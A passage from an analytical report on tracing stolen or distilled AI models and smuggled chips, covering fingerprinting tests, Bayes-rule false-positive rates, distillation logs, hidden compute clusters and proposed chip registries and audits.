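Error rates can change drastically with the sample. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reported almost no false positives and a high detection rate for its test, LLMPrint, on about 700 variants of five models. When Zhang and colleagues ran LLMPrint on their 770 pairs, it detected 7% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. One likely reason is that they often had to query the original and suspect models through different prompt formats. Researchers who propose a rival method may also set up the older one less carefully, and Stemma could do equally badly when others retest it.

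Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, compare what models are about to write. They give each model 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of France is", and list the 20 tokens it considers most likely to come next. The similarity for each sentence is:

overlap = tokens on both lists ÷ tokens on either list

Two lists of 20 tokens that share ten have an overlap of 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33. The main version takes these lists from a layer near the end of the model, so it needs access to the model's internals. A version that uses only the final output works slightly better on the same models, but an ordinary chat service may not show even the top few candidate tokens.

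Across 32 models, a randomly chosen pair from the same family scored higher than a pair from different families about 86% of the time. Wu and colleagues don't set a threshold for individual pairs, because the scores of related and unrelated models overlap. They also tried to find the parents of five models whose ancestry DeepSeek had published. The true parent was among the top two of 33 candidates every time but ranked first only once. The method is useful for narrowing a search to one family, but it is much weaker at identifying the parent.

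### Testing for the order of training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that language models memorize data from late in training better than data from early in training. The effect resembles a palimpsest, a parchment that someone has scraped clean and written on again, with traces of the older text still visible.

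Developers normally shuffle their data before training. The order is then as random as that of a shuffled pack of cards, and a model trained separately has no way to reflect it, even if it learned from exactly the same texts. To run the test, the developer takes a random sample of training passages, measures how probable the suspect model finds each one, and calculates:

ρ = rank correlation between a passage's probability and its position in training

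An independent model should give a value near zero, while a descendant should give a positive one. The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes them detectable because the strength of the evidence grows with ρ × √n, where n is the number of passages. A correlation of 0.1 needs about 3,100 passages to reach a p-value of one in 100 million. A correlation of 0.01 needs about 310,000. (A p-value is the chance that an independent model would produce a correlation at least this high.)

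Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. The three clearest failures were small models, and the fine-tuning that let them escape detection had also made them much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also showed that one widely used Pythia model seems to have been trained on a different version of the dataset than its documentation states.

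The investigator needs the original training data in the order it was used, which developers of closed models rarely disclose. Those developers can run the test themselves, or reveal the order of one harmless part of the data, such as Wikipedia articles, so outsiders can check the result.

An investigator who cannot access the suspect model can test text that it may have written. One approach counts phrases that the text shares with early and late training data, and needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another retrains the last part of the original model several times on reshuffled data, then checks whether the text fits the true order unusually well. A few hundred tokens can be enough, but the retraining takes a lot of compute. In experiments with very small models, the second approach stopped working once the owner had fine-tuned the suspect model on about 1% as much data as the original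 training run used.

| Test | Needed from the original | Needed from the suspect | Sample | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | All parameters | All parameters | 12 models in the main comparison | No error rate given |
| Stemma | Scores for answer options | Text answers | 56 models, 770 pairs | Catches 87.8% at 1% false positives |
| TokenPrint | Likeliest next tokens | Likeliest next tokens | 32 models, 496 pairs | Ranks a same-family pair higher 86% of the time |
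| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Training data in order | Probabilities, or text | Over 40 fine-tuned models | Exact p-value for each case |

### How many flagged pairs would be innocent

A false-positive rate of 1% doesn't mean that 99% of flagged pairs are guilty. That share also depends on the prior, meaning the proportion of tested pairs that really are related. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(related if flagged) = (t × p) ÷ (t × p + f × (1 − p))

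Here t is the share of related pairs that the test catches, f is the false-positive rate and p is the prior. Suppose an agency compares ten closed models with 1,000 models from other developers, and ten of the 10,000 pairs involve copied weights, so p is 0.1%. With Stemma's rates, the test flags about nine of those ten pairs and about 100 of the 9,990 unrelated pairs. About 92% of the flagged pairs are therefore unrelated.

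| Prior | Related pairs flagged, per 10,000 tested | Unrelated pairs flagged | Share of flagged pairs that are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,390 | 50 | 1% |
| 10% | 878 | 90 | 9% |
| 1% | 88 | 99 | 53% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 92% |

Nobody knows the right prior for stolen weights, because the rate of theft is so uncertain. But the prior should be much higher for a pair of models that investigators chose because of a specific lead, such as a copyright notice or a whistle-blower, than for one they found in a broad search.

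A second test with the same error rates would leave about eight real cases and one innocent pair, but only if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. If both tests flagged a pair because the two models had learned from the same websites, the second result would add almost no evidence. With the training-order test at a threshold of one in 100 million, the agency would have only about a one in 10,000 chance of flagging any innocent pair.

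### Weights, shared data and distillation

Bayes' rule treats a pair of models as either related or unrelated, but they can resemble each other for several reasons. Wu and colleagues found that shared training data can produce as much similarity as shared weights.

| Relationship | Pairs | Average overlap | After correcting for shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
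| One fine-tuned from the other | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The top two rows contain only three pairs each, so their order could easily change. But models that other organisations had trained on the same collection of texts also scored far above unrelated ones, even when their designs were quite different. Much of that kind of data is available worldwide, so a Chinese and an American model may answer alike because their developers collected the same web pages.

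The training-order test avoids this problem as long as the two developers shuffled their data separately. It would not work between Pythia models of different sizes, because they were trained on the same data in the same order and would share traces of that order without sharing any weights.

Distillation is harder to identify. DeepSeek made one of its smaller models by training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on answers from its own R1 model. Because the weights came from Meta, a comparison of parameters should point to Llama however much the model has learned from R1. Wu and colleagues checked how often such models begin a reply with the same token as DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. Llama matched it 69% of the time before distillation and 79% afterwards. But Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which is not one of DeepSeek's distilled models, matched it 86% of the time. An investigator without the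 original Llama for comparison would not see the ten-point rise and could not infer distillation from the 79% alone.

A positive result on the training-order test doesn't rule out distillation either. The p-value measures whether a suspect model is independent of the original training run, and a model trained on the original's answers is not independent. The fine-tuned models that Kuditipudi and colleagues tested had all inherited weights, so it is unclear how much of the training order would still be detectable after distillation.

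### Distillation in developers' logs

Usage logs measure distillation more directly than resemblance between models does. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with an average of roughly 670 exchanges each. According to Just Security, MiniMax was responsible for 13 million of the exchanges, and Google had reported similar attempts against its Gemini models.

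Anthropic later reported 151 million exchanges by operators linked to Alibaba, more than nine times the total for those three developers. The two counts cover different companies, and Anthropic may have become better at spotting distillation, so the difference doesn't mean that distillation grew ninefold.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that the alleged targets were versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies put the volume since late 2024 at "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" and thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware. According to CyberScoop, they also alleged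 that the companies spread requests across many accounts and platforms.

These counts are far better evidence of volume than anything available for stolen weights, but they have errors in both directions. Intermediaries remove information that would identify the customer, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, so developers will miss some distillation or blame the wrong company. Developers also have to guess the purpose of a request, and some people behind fraudulent accounts may just want to use a service that is not offered in their country.

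The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much capability moved. If an exchange averages about 1,000 tokens, as the agencies' wording roughly suggests, 16 million exchanges contain 16 billion tokens. That is about 0.1% of the 13 trillion tokens Huawei says it used to train Pangu. But a worked answer from a leading model can teach far more than an average web page. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help further train a large Qwen model, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report. A developer that looked only for unusually heavy use would probably miss a project of that size.

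China's embassy in Washington has denied such accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. In talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, NDTV reports. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. They are right that distillation is standard, and it is not in itself illegal, but their defence doesn't address the complaint about fraudulent accounts, which break the developers' terms of service whatever technique is used.

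The two sides also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. The US advisory calls it "the core" of the companies' strategy, not a supplement, and one US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers replied that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The White House's Michael Kratsios has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

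Usage logs record the answers a developer received, but they don't measure how much those answers improved its model. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the answers from American models and compare the results, which only the Chinese developers can do. Outsiders could check whether a company's progress slows after it loses access. Without such evidence, it is safer to call distillation "one factor", since published research shows that it helps but not that it accounts for most of the improvement.

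### Copies that nobody can test

Every fingerprint test needs something from the suspect, whether parameters, answers or a sample of text. An intelligence agency that runs a stolen model on its own servers need not release any of these. The share of thefts that fingerprints can reveal is therefore limited:

share of thefts revealed = share of stolen models open to testing × detection rate

If thieves expose one in ten stolen models to testing, and a fingerprint test identifies 87.8% of those, it will detect about 9% of thefts. Even a perfect test would detect only 10%.

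A careful thief could avoid even that exposure by privately distilling the stolen model into a new one and releasing only the new model. Comparing parameters would reveal no inherited weights, and the developer's logs would show no suspicious queries, because the thief would have queried the stolen model only on its own machines.

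## From an amount to a risk

A copied model does harm only if its holder has chips to run it, and the harm that smuggled chips can do depends on how many one holder controls. The 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate could be spread among thousands of small buyers or held by a few very large ones. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) compares an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The comparison gives a sense of the amount, but nobody has shown that the chips are in one or two places.

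### The same total in different hands

One way to define the risk is:

risk = chance that one holder passes a compute threshold × harm that this makes possible

The threshold is an amount of computing that someone considers dangerous, usually the number of operations in a single training run. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which state thresholds. The table lists the levels at which those four would ban training, along with the level in China's draft export list. It shows how many H100e would reach each level in about five months, assuming that each H100e performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and 40% of that in practice. A developer that trains with 16-bit numbers would need about twice as many H100e.

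| Operations in one training run | Where the threshold appears | H100e needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Ban in the strictest proposal | 100 |
| 10²⁵ | Ban in another proposal | 1,000 |
| 10²⁶ | China's draft export list | 10,000 |
| 10²⁷ | Ban in the two loosest proposals | 100,000 |

These thresholds are judgements about where danger begins, and they differ by a factor of 1,000. The US limit on renting compute to Chinese companies, about 750 H100s, is near the strict end. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the limit on the grounds that this much computing power can train or run advanced models.

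Suppose the threshold is 10²⁷ operations and a run that passes it would do 100 units of harm. The risk from 660,000 H100e then depends on how they are divided. If six holders have 110,000 each, all six have enough chips for such a run, but some may split them between projects or rent them out. If each has a 30% chance of completing the run, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%, and the risk is 88 units. If 6,600 holders have 100 each, about 1,000 of them would have to pool their chips. If the chance of that is 1%, the risk is 1 unit.

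Halving the total to 330,000 chips, with three large holders instead of six, lowers the risk only from 88 to 66. In this example, an official would learn far more from finding out who holds the chips than from estimating their number more accurately.

Spreading the chips out stops being safe when the threshold is low. At a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, each of the 6,600 small holders has enough compute. Even if only one in 1,000 would attempt a prohibited run, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. A distribution that looks harmless today may also become dangerous later. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to lower the compute that dangerous capabilities require, and they note that new training methods need less bandwidth between chips, which makes pooling easier.

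The calculation should also include the compute that holders already have. A Chinese company with 95,000 lawful H100e needs only 5,000 smuggled ones to reach a threshold of 100,000, while a newcomer with 50,000 smuggled ones remains well below it. The estimate should therefore measure how much the smuggled chips raise the chance of passing the threshold.

There is little public evidence about who ends up with the chips. Super Micro and Megaspeed dominate Epoch AI's list of cases, but they are suppliers, and each may have served one buyer or hundreds. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher behind the CNAS estimate, says that smuggled quantities range from a handful of GPUs to shipments of 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. The plans for western China placed about 80,000 chips at a single site. If that site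 received them, it alone would be close to the highest threshold in the table.

### How large a hidden cluster can be

A cluster is a group of chips that can work on one job. Comparing the number of chips produced with the number traced puts an upper limit of 3.36 million H100e on all smuggled compute, which is far too high to rule out a dangerous cluster. A cluster's physical needs set tighter limits.

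An H100 server needs roughly 1 kilowatt per chip, so 10,000 H100e draw about 10 megawatts (MW) and 100,000 draw about 100 MW. Almost all of that power turns into heat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 10 MW facility fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, and 3% of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious.

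| Size of facility | Power | Cooling | How easy it is to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Resembles a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite imagery reliably reveals data centres above about 10 MW. The figure comes from a single open analysis, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four of the smaller ones in its sample. Four misses are too few to establish where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do better. The analysis also did not test sites that their owners had deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to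 100,000 H100e, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

A fixed power limit also allows more H100e as chips become more efficient. The 141,000 H100e in the Super Micro case reportedly needed 100 MW, so 10 MW would power about 14,000 H100e of the same servers, not 10,000. An estimator should therefore keep the limit in megawatts and convert it to H100e separately for each generation of chips.

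Electricity records can supplement imagery if the utility cooperates. Data centres draw a high, steady load, but so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for investigators to examine each one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

More people also know about a large site, so someone is more likely to report it. If each of 300 people who know about a site has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 95% chance that at least one does. With 20 people, the chance is 18%. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Such rewards would probably work better on a salesman in Singapore than on an engineer at a site that the Chinese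 government protects.

Access to suppliers is another constraint, because failed chips need replacing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 450 replacements a year. The owner could keep spares, so a lack of suppliers would slow the cluster less than a shortage of power would.

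These limits all apply to hidden buildings, but smuggled chips can also sit in a well-known building, as the Blackwell rack in Shanghai did, and a satellite can't distinguish them from lawful ones. Epoch AI has traced 78% of the 20.2 million H100e produced to an owner, but it has identified the facilities that house only 15%. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. For now, an analyst can't exclude a large cluster just because nobody has listed it. The satellite results don't exclude a large total either, since 66 facilities of just under 10 MW could hold roughly all of the 660,000 H100e.

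### A stolen model needs chips

Running a model takes far less compute than training it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold the one-terabyte file of a trillion-parameter model, though in practice someone with the weights would use 16, or two ordinary servers. If the model performs two operations per parameter for each token and the chips reach 12% of their theoretical speed, the 16 would produce nearly 2,000 tokens a second, which is plenty for a small team but far too few to serve the public.

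In the example above, none of the 6,600 small holders could train a leading model, but each could run six copies of a stolen one. A theft of weights can therefore turn scattered chips from a minor worry into a serious one. It would also make the US limit on rented compute less useful, because 16 chips are only about 2% of the amount that requires a licence. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten examined would monitor clusters above 16 H100s. This would cover the case here, but inspectors would have to find facilities that look like any other office.

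The chance that someone abroad has a working copy is:

P(working copy) = P(copy gets out) × P(enough chips, if a copy gets out)

The second probability has to be the chance that the likely thief has enough chips. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model's weights leak this year, and that 20% of organisations interested in them have enough chips. Multiplying the two gives 1%. But if the only plausible thief is an intelligence agency with a 95% chance of having enough chips, the result is 4.75%. For an open model, the first probability is 1, so the result depends only on the second.

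### Which record would help most

Four kinds of record could improve the estimates, and they are at very different stages.

| Record | Status in early December 2026 | Estimate it would improve |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of suspected diversion | In the Chip Security Act, not yet law | Number of known cases |
| Location checks | In the same bill as one option; Nvidia has begun to require its own software | Whereabouts of new chips |
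| Central chip registry | Proposed | Share of chips missing |
| Customer checks by data centres | In force since 19 November | Rented compute |

The Chip Security Act dates from May 2025. The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026 and that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it by November. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the final defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, but it has passed an annual defence bill every year for half a century.

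The Act would require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). These notices would do little to improve the estimate because, like Lui's indictment, they would raise both the number of known cases and the detection rate. Suppliers must already file monthly reports under the November rule, but these cover recipients with American parent companies, which are probably the least likely to divert chips.

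A location check times how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server at a known place. The chip signs its reply with a key that no other chip has. A signal takes about one millisecond to travel 100 kilometres through fibre and back, so a reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy, so the check can't show that a chip is in China.

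Nvidia's version is a free program called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use it. The program runs on more than 100,000 GPUs, around 1% of the world's AI compute. It sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled stock by itself, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse.

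Owners who install the software are unlikely to have sold their chips to smugglers, so the replies are not missing at random. The chips that don't reply are the informative ones, and nobody can count them without a list of all the chips that should reply.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a registry in which BIS would record the serial number and owner of every controlled chip. BIS already has quantities and buyers from licence applications and export filings, but these show what companies shipped, not what is at a site now. A registry would probably narrow the smuggling estimate most, because inspectors could draw a random sample from it and measure the missing share directly. It could also show how many chips each owner has, which the risk calculation needs, and could cover chips from 2024 and 2025 if manufacturers kept the serial numbers, as Gigabyte did. The Chip Security Act, by contrast,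 would mainly cover new exports, and its March text gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirements.

For rented compute, customer checks are much more useful, because a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers must now presume a prohibited use if a data centre refuses to give information about its customers. BIS could probably narrow King's range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e a great deal by collecting the answers and adding them up.

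### What a 5% audit could show

Suppose a registry lists 200,000 chips at 400 data centres in South-East Asia, 500 at each. An analyst's 90% interval for the number missing is 8,000 to 44,000, about as wide in proportion as Epoch AI's interval for smuggling. Inspectors then look for a random 5% of the chips, or 10,000, and can't find 1,000 of them. The missing share is about 10%, with a margin of:

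1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

The interval shrinks to between 19,000 and 21,000 chips.

The result depends on drawing the sample chip by chip. A sample of 10,000 chips drawn that way would be spread over all 400 sites, so inspectors might prefer to visit 20 random sites and count everything there. They would still count 10,000 chips, but if smugglers empty whole sites, the inspectors have effectively made only 20 observations. Finding two empty sites out of 20 is compatible with a missing share of about 2% to 28%, or roughly 4,000 to 57,000 chips. On its own, this interval is worse than the one the analyst started with.

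| Method | Chips checked | Chips missing | 90% interval for all 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | None | Unknown | 8,000–44,000 |
| Random chips | 10,000 | 1,000 | 19,000–21,000 |
| Random sites | 10,000 | 1,000 | 4,000–57,000 |
| Smaller sample of random chips | 1,000 | 100 | 17,000–23,000 |

The last row shows that a 0.5% sample would be nearly as good. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could take one without visiting every site by picking serial numbers at random and giving each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, but 1,000 chips would be far easier to manage than 10,000.

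Refusals would add more uncertainty than sampling error. If the owners of 500 of the 10,000 sampled chips turned inspectors away and 1,000 others were missing, the true share missing could be anywhere from 10% to 15%, or 20,000 to 30,000 chips in total, even before allowing for sampling error. A small audit with full cooperation is therefore better than a large one that many owners can decline.

An owner may have scrapped missing chips or moved them to another site in the same country, so they were not necessarily smuggled. The chips inspectors find may also be fakes, like the dummy servers in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and, for stronger proof, having a powered-on chip confirm its identity with its built-in key.

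The audit would also measure the detection rate that Epoch AI had to borrow from tax evasion and fraud. If the audit confirmed that smugglers took all the missing chips, and investigators had already known about 5,000 of them, the rate would be between 24% and 26%. Estimates made with those two rates would differ by less than a tenth, compared with sixfold across Epoch AI's range of 10–60%. The measured rate might not apply outside South-East Asia, but inspectors could obtain it without entering China, because they only need to establish which chips have left.

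The Chip Security Act may not produce an audit of this kind. As drafted, it would accept inspections, company statements or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department would choose among them, and an estimator would learn very little from owners' statements. Rehman (2026) also points out in *Basic Problems with the Chip Security Act* that the March text calls for "periodic" audits, which owners could prepare for. Rehman has no legal training and the final text may differ, but the concern that owners could prepare is sound.

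### Objections to tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked about his account. But "infeasible" is no longer a convincing objection, because researchers have built a basic version of the tracking for the H100 and Nvidia now advertises its own location tool.

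Doubts about reliability are more serious, because few of these tools have been tested against an owner who wants to cheat. Genuine replies vary in speed, and each millisecond of tolerance adds about 100 kilometres of uncertainty. A stricter time limit reduces that uncertainty but causes more false alarms. If it rejects one genuine reply in 1,000 and BIS checks a million chips a day, 1,000 chips will fail every day even though they are where they should be. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) propose in *5G CATS* that a chip be flagged only after nine failures in 1,000 checks, which should reduce false alarms to about one in a million if the failures are independent. They have tested their system only in simulation. Location checks also miss chips in transit, since a chip can't reply until someone installs it.

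Cost is a weak objection to location checks. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and a network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, while Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in a single recent quarter from selling less advanced chips to China. Cost is a stronger objection to inspections, because visits to data centres take far more staff and BIS is already short of money. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore inspect only risky exports and let accredited private auditors do some of the work. Targeting risky exports makes sense for catching smugglers, but an analyst who treated the results as a random sample would overestimate the missing share.

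Nvidia has also objected on security grounds, arguing in August 2025 that "kill switches" and "backdoors" in its chips would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). A location check needs neither, because it can report a chip's identity and response time without stopping the chip or reading what it computes. But the worry has some basis, since several of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list include kill switches, and the system Rajaraman and colleagues designed would halt a chip that keeps failing its checks.

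A registry would also reduce companies' privacy, because a list of who owns which chips would reveal their plans to competitors. The US government already keeps export filings confidential for commercial reasons, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving accredited auditors secure access to them. An estimator would need less detail than the auditors, since totals by country and by size of owner would be enough to calculate the amount missing and how concentrated the remaining chips are.
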